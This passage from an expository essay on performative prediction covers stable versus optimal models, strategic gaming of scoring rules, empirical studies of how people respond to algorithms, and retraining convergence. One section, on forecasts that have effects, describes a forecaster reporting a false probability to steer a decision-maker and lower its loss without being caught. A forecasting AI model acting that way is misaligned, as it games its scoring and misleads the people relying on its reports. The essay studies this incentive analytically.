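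PR(θ) = 0.25 − (0.2 + 0.25θ)² + (0.2 − 0.75θ)².

A bank that ignores its own effect fits its model to the old records and chooses θ = 0.2. Once the model is in use, the true probability for a good record is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.75, but the model predicts 0.70. The loss is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.05² = 0.190.

A model is stable when its prediction matches the probability that the prediction causes. That requires θ = 0.2 + 0.25θ, so θ = 0.2/0.75 = 0.267. Predicted and actual repayment are then both 76.7%, so the error part of the loss is zero and the total loss is 0.767 × 0.233 = 0.179.

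The formula for the performative risk multiplies out to 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ². Its slope, −0.4 + θ, is zero at θ = 0.4, so this is the optimal model. It predicts a 90% chance of repayment for applicants with a good record, and 80% of them repay. The model's loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1² = 0.170.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, good record | Actual repayment, good record | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from error | Total loss |
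|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

The old records also give the bank a misleading estimate of the model's loss. The model with θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210 on those records but 0.190 in use. A bank that monitored only the average loss would think the model was doing better than expected, even though its forecasts had become wrong by five percentage points. To catch this, the bank has to compare predicted with actual frequencies.

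### Steering

The optimal model has the largest forecasting error of the three but the lowest loss, because its exaggerated forecasts push repayment rates away from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. For applicants with poor records, its 10% forecast lowers the repayment rate to 20%, compared with 23.3% under the stable model and 30% with no model. This reduces the loss, which measures only how close the predictions are to the outcomes.

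Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning (fitting the data as they are) from steering (moving people towards data that are easier to fit). Suppose the bank uses the stable model and considers switching to θ = 0.4. On current data the new model looks worse, with a loss of 0.197 against 0.179. But deploying it changes the data and lowers its loss by 0.027, which is more than the difference. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) gives the extreme case, a loss of 1 − y, which doesn't depend on the prediction and rewards only steering people towards y = 1.

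A firm can steer people only as far as they respond to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this by the firm's performative power, the largest average change in people's data that it could cause with its available actions. A firm with no performative power can learn about people but can't steer them. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. By this measure, a single operator could change how people cross the road if its cars made up most of a town's traffic, but not if it had only a handful of cars there.

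The bank can confirm that a model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use and checking that no other model fits the data better. Confirming that it is optimal is harder, because the bank would need to know what data every other model would have produced. Even the check for stability depends on whose data the bank has. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers models that affect both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the sample but is wrong about the population.

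### What the framework leaves out

Lucas wanted an account of why people act as they do, but performative prediction does not require one. The map D can be any function from models to distributions. An operator can deploy a model and refit it to the new data without knowing whether pedestrians became bolder by calculation, by habit or by copying each other. But the refitted model, like the equations Lucas criticised, cannot be relied on to predict what people would do under a rule that nobody has tried.

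The basic framework also has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. Pedestrians who take months to learn that the car always yields do not fit this, unless D describes the behaviour they eventually settle into. Later researchers have allowed the data to move gradually towards a new distribution.

### People who change their features

Strategic classification supplies one mechanism for D. People know the decision rule and change their features to get a better decision. Someone with features x who faces the rule f_θ chooses new features x′ to maximise

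f_θ(x′) − c(x, x′),

the value of the decision minus the cost of the change. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction.

In an invented example, a lender sees a credit score for each applicant, and the scores are spread evenly. Applicants who start at 60 or above repay, and the others do not. A loan is worth 10 to every applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point without making anyone more likely to repay. The lender can find out afterwards who would have repaid. If it approves everyone with a score of at least 60, applicants who start in the fifties will raise their scores to 60, and it will lend to all of them.

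With a threshold of 70, paying to reach it is worthwhile only for applicants who start at 60 or above, and the lender makes no mistakes. This rule is performatively optimal, but reliable applicants who start between 60 and 70 now pay up to 10 for a loan they already deserved. Researchers call such costs social burden.

A lending threshold of 66 is stable but not optimal. Applicants who start between 56 and 66 all move to 66, where 60% of them repay. The lender sees nobody between 56 and 66 and mostly good risks at 66, so it has no reason, based on its data, to move the threshold. But the lender is still lending to applicants who started between 56 and 60 and will default.

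These results depend on everyone behaving strategically. Suppose one applicant in ten never adjusts their score. At a threshold of 70, the lender now sees a few reliable applicants in the sixties and lowers the threshold to 60. Applicants from the fifties then move up again, the lender responds to the new data by raising the threshold, and no threshold is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a general result of this kind by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, who also criticised the standard assumptions for producing sharp jumps in behaviour that often do not match what people do.

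A lender's model can change its own data in two ways. Its predictions influence interest rates, which can affect whether borrowers default, and applicants can alter their payment patterns to suit the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a lender might account for the effect of interest rates by predicting the risk of default at each rate separately. They consider the applicants' adjustments harder to fix.

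### Truthful forecasts that have effects

People who pay for forecasts often use a proper scoring rule, such as squared loss, under which a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome does best by reporting an honest probability. This guarantee can fail when forecasts affect outcomes, as in the coin example, where the best-scoring model predicts 90% and the truth is 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it usually does fail. Even when exactly one correct forecast exists and people's reaction dampens the forecast's influence, the report with the highest expected score is almost never the correct one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If the forecast's influence is bounded and there are only two possible outcomes, they can construct scoring rules that bring the best report as close as they like to a correct one, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

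Another option is to train a forecaster to fit the data its earlier forecasts produced, leaving its influence on those data out of the training objective. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* recommends this for AI systems that answer questions, because the system then does not optimise for which correct forecast comes about. In the bank-run example, the forecaster might still settle on 90% instead of 10%, depending on where training started.

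Boeken and colleagues have the forecaster make a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action that people might take in response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster would predict many infections without social distancing and few with it, and this forecast is correct whichever the policymakers choose. The method works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action. At the crossing, the forecast would be that 10% of pedestrians will step out if the car goes into service and 2% if it does not. Both figures can be right, and the verifier needs the 10% figure.

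Conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each possible action, ensure that an accurate forecast exists, but the forecaster can still have an incentive to steer the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an outcome that a decision-maker wants has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the expected loss falls to 0.19 because the outcome of that action is easier to predict. Nobody discovers that the 20% figure is false, because the decision-maker never takes the better action. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule prevents this.

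One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a smaller reward for accuracy. This requires knowing the minimum difference in value between any two actions. Another is to use repeated outcomes under the same action to estimate how much of the loss comes from unpredictability, then subtract that amount. In the coin example, this would leave losses of 0.0025, 0 and 0.010, and the stable model would have the lowest.

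Neither remedy checks a forecast about an action that nobody takes. If the modellers at the crossing overestimate how many people will step out in front of the automated car, the verifier will reject the car. The car will then never use the crossing, so nobody will be able to discover the error by counting pedestrians.

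## How strongly do people and institutions respond to algorithms?

The rise from 2% to 10% at the crossing was invented. The proof there holds only if at most 4% of people step out, so it matters whether a real response would raise the share to 3% or to 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call the relevant quantity the sensitivity of the response map. It is an upper bound on how far the distribution of behaviour moves per unit of change in the model. If the sensitivity is zero, people behave the same way whatever model the operator deploys.

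Experimenters cannot measure sensitivity directly. They compare two or three policies, which gives a lower bound on sensitivity, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Their experiments also measure different outcomes, from text messages to profit margins, so nobody can average the results into one figure. The results do show how large some responses have been, and under what conditions.

### A scoring formula in Nairobi

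Some Kenyan lenders offer small loans by phone and score applicants on how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan when Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how people respond to these scores for *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They built an app that imitated a lender, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed it. Because financial regulations ruled out real loans, the app paid weekly cash rewards of about the size of a typical loan, under $5.

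The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. In some weeks, everyone received the same reward whatever they did, to show their normal habits. In other weeks, the researchers paid each person for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 12 shillings per incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A shilling was worth about one US cent. In the last part of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. A formula with at most three features set the payment.

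In the weeks with a single price, people's responses depended heavily on how hard each behaviour was to change. Each cent of reward increased the number of texts they sent 49 times as much as the number of people they called in working hours. The researchers used these weeks to estimate a cost for each behaviour, assuming that each extra action is harder than the last. If the nth extra action costs c × n cents, a person who earns β cents per action will stop after β/c extra actions. The estimates of c imply the following responses to a reward of one cent.

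| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Making the average call a second longer | 3.1 million | practically none |

The separate estimates are imprecise. The direct estimate for texts is 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16, but a joint test gives strong evidence that the rewards changed behaviour. Changing behaviour was about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th, and 9% easier for people who called themselves technically skilled than for the rest.

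In the final weeks the researchers hid the formula from some participants and showed it to others, along with a calculator for working out what they would earn. About 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction that paid among those who could see the formula, compared with 38% among those who could not. The income formula rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts, but people who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners made about 5 fewer calls and sent 12 more texts. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, cite these noisy responses in criticising models in which everyone games a rule perfectly.

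Disclosure made the formulas less accurate. Their typical error, the gap between what they paid and what the researchers wanted to pay, rose 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64 (95% interval roughly 11% to 35%). A formula designed in advance to allow for gaming had an error only 9% above the $3.78.

The 23% is an average over several target characteristics. For the income formula alone, the error rose only from $3.55 to $3.68, which is well within the noise. Participants also had help. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes focus groups on how best to shift each feature. The researchers then discussed such methods with everyone who joined, to imitate what borrowers would eventually find out for themselves. Borrowers without this help might shift the features less in a week, though determined borrowers might shift them far more over a year. Björkegren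 and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 from the lender in a single day and vanished.

### Guessing the rule

Most people judged by an algorithm, like the Kenyans who could not see the formula, have to act on a guess. Job applicants often guess that AI particularly values analytical qualities, and *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that they therefore present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI system to assess them. The evidence comes from twelve studies with 13,342 participants, including real job applications and online experiments, according to the University of St.Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*.

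Here people respond to a label, so an employer could program an AI system with exactly the criteria its recruiters had been using and still receive different applications. In the notation used for the crossing, D depends on both π and what people believe about π. A behavioural model that takes only the actual rule as input will miss this part of the response. But the applicants changed only how they described themselves, which is easy to do, and this does not show that they would study or work differently.

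Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people work differently when they expect an AI to grade them. They paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told some that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would, on the same three criteria. A caption earned an extra $1 if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph among workers with the same kind of grader, so a lenient grader would not make the bonus easier to earn.

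The workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, against 229 characters in 94 seconds for the other group. At equal length, their captions were worse by 12% to 20% of a standard deviation, whether doctoral students or a language model judged them. These workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, an increase of about 10 percentage points. All of this happened in one session of about 75 minutes, too short for anyone to learn from their earnings whether longer captions earned more.

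Professional tennis umpires had far more at stake and years to adjust. Almog and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Almog, Martin and two other economists, which found that introducing automated review changed how many mistakes umpires made and what kind. Nobody had reviewed the calls before, so the change may have come from being reviewed at all rather than from being reviewed by AI.

People may also behave differently if they think an AI system is learning from them. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports that participants in a bargaining game played more fairly when told that their choices would train an AI system. This is a problem for anyone collecting data for a behavioural model, because people who know what the data is for may behave better than they usually do.

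### Responding to what a machine does

Pedestrians at a crossing respond to how the car behaves rather than trying to improve a score. The closest laboratory evidence comes from economic games. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played against another person or an AI agent. One of the games was chicken, which Millard-Ball had used to analyse pedestrians and self-driving cars. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but cooperated less with them and exploited them more. Almog and colleagues also cite a review of 162 studies as evidence that people play differently against computers than against people.

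If Karpus and colleagues are right, some people would step out in front of a self-driving car more often than in front of a human driver, even if the car were no more reliable, because they feel less obliged to return a machine's consideration. The players in the experiments met only once, for small sums and with no risk of injury, so the results are weak evidence about how many pedestrians would do this.

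Evidence from roads is thinner. *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, the 2020 paper by Peng Liu and colleagues that Dalrymple and colleagues cited on aggressive drivers, is a survey of what people said they would do. In an earlier field experiment, in 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues observed what people actually did. They hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, and drove what appeared to be an empty car up to a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The 67 participants mostly dealt with it smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

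These findings are compatible, since the 67 people had no previous experience of how such a car behaves. To measure the response that matters at the crossing, researchers would need counts from the same streets before driverless cars arrived and after the cars had been in service for many months.

Operators of driverless taxis publish crash rates more readily than counts of how often people step out in front of the cars. In 2025, researchers at Waymo reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer, but it does not measure how pedestrians have responded to them. If five times as many people stepped out, and the cars failed to stop for them one-sixtieth as often, crashes would still fall by about 92%.

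Professional Go players appear to have adapted to AI. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals played better after the first superhuman programs appeared in the mid-2010s. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the timing fits. A model of professional play from 2015 would have underestimated human opponents a few years later, even though nobody was trying to game it.

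### Officials, investors and petrol stations

Institutions also respond to algorithms, and they often have more to gain than individuals and more people to work on a response. Colombia uses a score from a household survey to decide which families qualify for social programmes. In a 2011 study of how officials manipulated the score, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that when the government released the scoring formula to local officials, a cluster of households suddenly appeared just on the eligible side of the threshold. There was no reason for so many families to reach the same income just then, so the cluster is good evidence that disclosure caused the change. It was larger where elections for mayor were closely fought. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The case is only an analogy for AI, since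 the rule was a formula applied to a questionnaire.

A similar worry led to an experiment in Indonesia, which also involved no AI. The government added a question about flat-screen televisions to the census that it used to target aid, but only in randomly chosen provinces. In a later survey, households there reported 16% fewer such televisions. Abhijit Banerjee and his co-authors found no change in sales, so people had kept buying televisions but reported fewer of them, which was easy to do.

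Investors respond strongly to predictions because they can profit from them directly. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics of companies that academic papers had found to predict share returns. An investor who reads such a paper can buy the shares with high predicted returns, which pushes up their prices and shrinks the future gain. Compared with the period the original papers studied, returns from trading on these predictors were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

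McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that statistical luck could have added to the original findings, which leaves at least 32 percentage points as the response to publication. Their method therefore separates a model that was wrong from the start from one that became wrong because people acted on it. The fall was incomplete partly because acting on a prediction is expensive for some shares, and the predictors kept more of their value among shares that were risky to hold or hard to trade.

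Pricing software at German petrol stations is a direct example of an AI policy, and some of those responding to it used similar software. The software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. In the 2020 version of their paper, they compared areas with exactly two stations. Profit margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted the software but did not change when only one did.

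The increase took about a year to appear, which Assad and her co-authors interpret as a sign that the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other. The inferred adoption dates could be wrong, and stations that buy software may differ from those that do not, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The delay is the main worry for a verifier, because someone who modelled the competitor's prices from the first six months of data would have had an accurate model but overestimated how long it would stay accurate.

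### Who has to act on a prediction

Sometimes people barely respond, even to a system designed to change what they do. Wisconsin's public schools receive predictions of which pupils are at risk of dropping out. In 2023 Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe published an evaluation based on nearly a decade of records. They found that the predictions ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

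A dropout prediction changes nothing until a teacher acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes hospital systems where staff do act on predictions. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon be back can prompt extra care that keeps the patient at home. A forecast that a patient will die can lead staff to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. The same kind of risk score can therefore barely affect outcomes in one institution and change them greatly in another, depending on the decisions staff base on it. A model of D should include the staff who read the score as well as the people it describes.

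A search engine influences people directly, because they choose from the results it shows them. In 2024 Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt measured how much performative power this gives it. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results, as a change to the ranking algorithm might. Over tens of thousands of clicks, results that the extension moved down the page lost a large share of their visitors. Many users clicked on whatever came first, a habit that a platform can exploit immediately, even if users don't know how the ranking works or that it has changed.

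### What makes a response large

The Kenyan estimate of a person's response, β/c, includes two of the factors that matter, the stakes (β) and the difficulty of changing the behaviour (c). In Nairobi, responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward. With the reward held at one cent, people sent 29 extra texts a week but hardly lengthened their calls, a difference due only to how hard each behaviour was to change. Difficulty also helps explain why Indonesian households changed their answers but not their televisions.

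Whether people can see the rule affects the direction of their response more than whether they respond at all. Kenyans who could not see the formula still stood to gain from their scores, but they often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Colombian officials needed the formula to move households across the threshold precisely. Job applicants who cannot see the rule make a shared guess about it, which can be harder to model than gaming because a modeller cannot work out the guess from the true rule alone.

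Responses also take time, from an instant for a click to several years. People can text more with a week's notice. The pricing programs took about a year, and the man with 30 SIM cards took several months. Fybish and Susnjak note that a feedback loop's effects may become observable only after a model has been in use for some time. A measurement taken a month after deployment may therefore be too early.

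Some of the largest responses come from the analogies, in Colombia and the stock market, where the stakes were high, the rule was public and people had years to act. Most of the direct evidence on AI systems comes from short experiments with small rewards, in which participants could not see the rule. The effects in those experiments are modest, but they would probably have been modest whether or not an AI set the rule, so they are weak evidence that people respond mildly to AI. At German petrol stations, where real money was at stake for years, the response to an AI policy was large.

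The crossing has most of the features that go with a large response. Stepping out early saves a few seconds on every trip and takes no effort. The rule is easy to see, and people who live nearby have months to notice it. The risk of injury discourages stepping out, at least until people trust the car. On this evidence, the share who step out would probably start near 2% and climb with experience. The eventual share is much harder to estimate, because none of the studies observed people at a crossing for long enough to see where it levelled off.

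## Does retraining on the new behaviour repair the model?

When their data change, organisations that run predictive models routinely collect recent data, refit the model and deploy it again. An operator whose pedestrian count had gone out of date would probably do the same. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this routine repeated risk minimisation, and they worked out when it converges.

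As before, L(θ, φ) is the average loss of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. If θ_t is the model now in service, the next one is

θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t), the θ that minimises L(θ, θ_t).

Each refit treats the latest data as if the new model will not change them. A model θ is stable if refitting returns it unchanged, so G(θ) = θ.

In the coin example, where the coin stands for a loan, the best fit to data collected under θ_t is 0.2 + 0.25θ_t. A bank that starts from old records, with no model in use, goes through these rounds.

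| Round | θ | Predicted repayment, good record | Actual repayment, good record | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% | 76.25% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 76.25% | 76.56% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.2656 | 76.56% | 76.64% | 0.08 |

The bank always predicts the previous round's repayment rate. The error falls to a quarter of its previous size each round, and θ approaches the stable value of 0.2667.

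### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens whenever three conditions hold. The first is that the loss is β-smooth, meaning its slope with respect to the model's parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. The second is that the loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl and its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

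The third condition concerns how people respond to the model. The response map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Distance between distributions is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

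If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ_PS, and after t rounds

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

Mathematicians call this a linear rate because the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. In the coin example, β and γ are equal, so the factor is ε = 0.25, as in the table.

The proof is short when the model has one parameter. Take two models, θ and θ′, and their refits, G(θ) and G(θ′). On the data from θ′, the loss has zero slope at G(θ′), because that is its lowest point. On the data from θ, the slope at the same point can be at most βε|θ − θ′|, since the data have moved by at most ε|θ − θ′| and the slope changes by at most β per unit. But the loss on the data from θ has its lowest point at G(θ), so strong convexity makes its slope at G(θ′) at least γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)|. Putting the two together gives

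|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) |θ − θ′|.

Refitting therefore brings any two models closer together when εβ/γ is below one, and repeated refitting takes them all to the same point.

### When it does not converge

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weakly people respond to the model. Suppose the loss is yθ, the model θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ, where ε is positive. The only stable model is θ = 0. If θ starts out positive, the outcome is positive, so retraining gives −1. The outcome then turns negative, and the next retraining gives 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 for ever, however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar alternation for a non-smooth loss with a sharp corner.

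When people respond strongly to a model's predictions, retraining can also fail by never reaching a stable model. Suppose that predicting θ makes the outcome 1 + εθ. Retraining with squared error then replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, the successive models are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1 they are 1, 2, 3, 4, and no stable model exists. With ε = 2 they are 1, 3, 7, 15, moving away from the stable model at −1.

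At the crossing, the verifier's 4% limit makes the response jump, so retraining would alternate instead. The share rises to 10% whenever the verifier passes the car and falls back to 2% whenever it rejects the car.

The theorem's condition guarantees that retraining converges, but retraining can also converge when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with records of 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people responded weakly to the model and diverged when they responded strongly. Only the weakest response they tried met the condition, but retraining also converged at a response strength dozens of times above the theorem's limit.

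Partial updates do not avoid the limit. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues studied operators who take small steps towards a better fit instead of refitting completely, and found the same threshold of γ/β. They also found that deploying the model after every observation generally did better than collecting many observations first when people responded weakly to the model, and worse when they responded strongly.

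*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the failure of retraining past the threshold does not prove that a stable model is hard to find by other means. But according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist, or finding it may be PPAD-hard, which puts it among fixed-point problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. That paper instead defines stability for a mixture of models. A mixture would be awkward to verify, because the verifier would have to cover every model in it and people's response to each.

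### The distance between stable and optimal

Retraining looks for a stable model, while the model with the lowest loss on its own data may be another one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two cannot be far apart if people respond weakly:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ,

where θ_PO is the optimal model and L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Let d be the distance between the models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because of the curvature. Moving from those data to its own can lower the optimal model's loss by at most L_z εd. The optimal model does at least as well overall, so γd²/2 cannot exceed L_z εd, and the bound follows. In the coin example the bound is 0.25 and the true distance is 0.133.

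When the bound is weak, the stable model's loss can be much larger than the optimal model's. If the coin instead has μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, retraining still converges because ε is below 1, and the stable model correctly predicts that 75% of applicants with good records will repay. Its loss is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts that all of them will repay, and although only 90% do, its loss is 0.10.

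Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, give a formula for the gap in a simple setting. A model predicts a number θ, and the outcomes then have mean μ₀ + μθ and standard deviation σ₀ + σθ. If the prediction shifts only the mean (σ = 0), the stable and optimal models coincide. If it also changes the spread, the stable model's loss exceeds the optimal loss by the fraction

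σ²/(1 − μ)².

With μ₀ = 1 and the other three constants equal to 0.5, retraining settles at a prediction of 2, which is the true mean of the outcomes that follow. The optimal prediction is 0.5, which has half the loss even though the mean outcome is then 1.25. The lower prediction has a lower loss because it keeps the outcomes closer together.

Kabra and Patel describe such cases as a catastrophic failure of retraining, which is fair if the aim is low loss. But a verifier wants to know what people will do, and the stable model is the better of the two for that purpose because its prediction is right.

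Their result on small samples is more troubling for a verifier. If the operator collects the same number of observations in every round, the model never settles, because each round's sampling error changes people's behaviour in the next. With μ = 0.9, the long-run typical error is about 2.3 times what it would be with no feedback. The operator can remove this error by collecting slowly growing samples, or by penalising changes from the previous model more heavily each round.

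Kabra and Patel also show that penalising large predictions can move the resting point of retraining to the optimal model. In the example above, the right penalty weight is 1.5. Computing it requires all four constants, so the operator must already know how people respond. They accept that this makes the method impractical as it stands.

The data may also be incomplete. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on the observed cases can remove the guarantee of convergence. They instead minimise the worst-case loss over a confidence interval for the missing outcomes, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point.

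### Which signals survive

A more favourable result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He supposes that the average outcome is a·q(x) + b·h(x). Here h(x) is the deployed prediction for item x, q(x) is something the model does not influence, such as the quality of a video, and a and b are their strengths. Refitting with squared loss and a penalty of weight δ on large predictions gives

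h_{t+1} = (a·q + b·h_t)/(1 + δ).

This converges to a multiple of q whenever b lies between 0 and 1 + δ. An operator can therefore ensure convergence under positive feedback of any strength by making δ large enough.

Suppose a video's viewing time depends 10% on its quality and 90% on the platform's own prediction, which decides how prominently the video appears. On quality alone, video A would be watched for 10 minutes and video B for 5, but the first model predicts 5 for A and 10 for B. With no penalty, the model ranks A above B from the seventh refit, and after 22 refits each prediction is within half a minute of its quality-only value.

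With strong feedback, retraining gets only the ranking right. The penalty leaves every prediction too low by a factor of 1 + δ, so if b = 3 and δ = 5, actual viewing times are six times the predictions. The ranking is enough for a platform that only ranks videos. At the crossing, however, the proof depends on whether the share is above or below 4%, and knowing only that commuters step out more than tourists would not settle it. Even the ranking can be wrong if the feedback is stronger for some items or people than for others.

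Hardt also shows how to calculate the stable value from three successive models, without further retraining. In the coin example the first three values of θ are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. The second change is a quarter of the first, so the feedback is 0.25 and the stable value is 0.2/0.75. But the calculation assumes that the response is linear and stays the same from one round to the next. Pedestrians who are still learning would violate the second assumption.

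### Policies that change their surroundings

An automated car makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what it meets next. Researchers in reinforcement learning describe such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action determine a reward and the probability of each next state. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the rewards and these probabilities depend on the deployed policy. One of their motivating examples is a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

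A policy is stable here if it gets the most reward in the environment it creates. It is optimal if no other policy gets more reward when each is evaluated in the environment it creates. Their example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action A with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for A and ½ + εθ for B. B gives more reward whenever θ is above zero, so a learner who retrains ends up always choosing B, and both actions then give ½. Choosing A a quarter of the time would give an average reward of ½ + ε/8, but a learner retraining in that environment would switch to B because its reward is higher.

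Retraining gets stuck in an even simpler way in the simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The reward for each action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. The starting policy chooses each of four actions a quarter of the time, so all four give the same reward and retraining never changes the policy. A policy that always took one action would get four times the reward.

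Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner adds a large enough penalty on concentrating its time in few states and actions. With S states, a discount factor g that sets the weight of future rewards, and sensitivities ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transitions, the weight of the penalty must exceed

12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − g)⁴.

For 25 states, g = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, that is about 19 million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, a penalty that large far outweighs them, and the learner would mostly spread its time evenly. Smaller penalties may work in practice, since the condition is only sufficient, but the guarantee provides little information about a useful policy.

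Later work extends the theorem to cases relevant to a street. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, study problems with very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers surroundings that depend on their own past as well as on the policy, as when people take months to adjust. It finds convergence under a similar condition.

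Sampling is harder than it is in prediction, because the learner can observe the changed environment only by acting under its current policy. A car that always yields collects no data on how people behave around a car that sometimes does not yield.

### Accurate and still unsafe

These theorems all concern loss or reward, but a safety specification has to hold during the rounds of retraining. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, between retrainings the operator is running a model that does not fit the data it causes.

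Suppose that after each round the engineers at the crossing refit the model's share of people who step out, then improve the car's braking until the verifier finds a risk of exactly 2 in 100,000, the limit. People notice that the car is safer, and more of them step out. In this invented example, the true share is 9% plus half the share in the model.

| Round | Share in the model | Car fails to stop | Risk the verifier finds, per 100,000 | True share | True risk, per 100,000 |
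|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 10% | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 14% | 2.8 |
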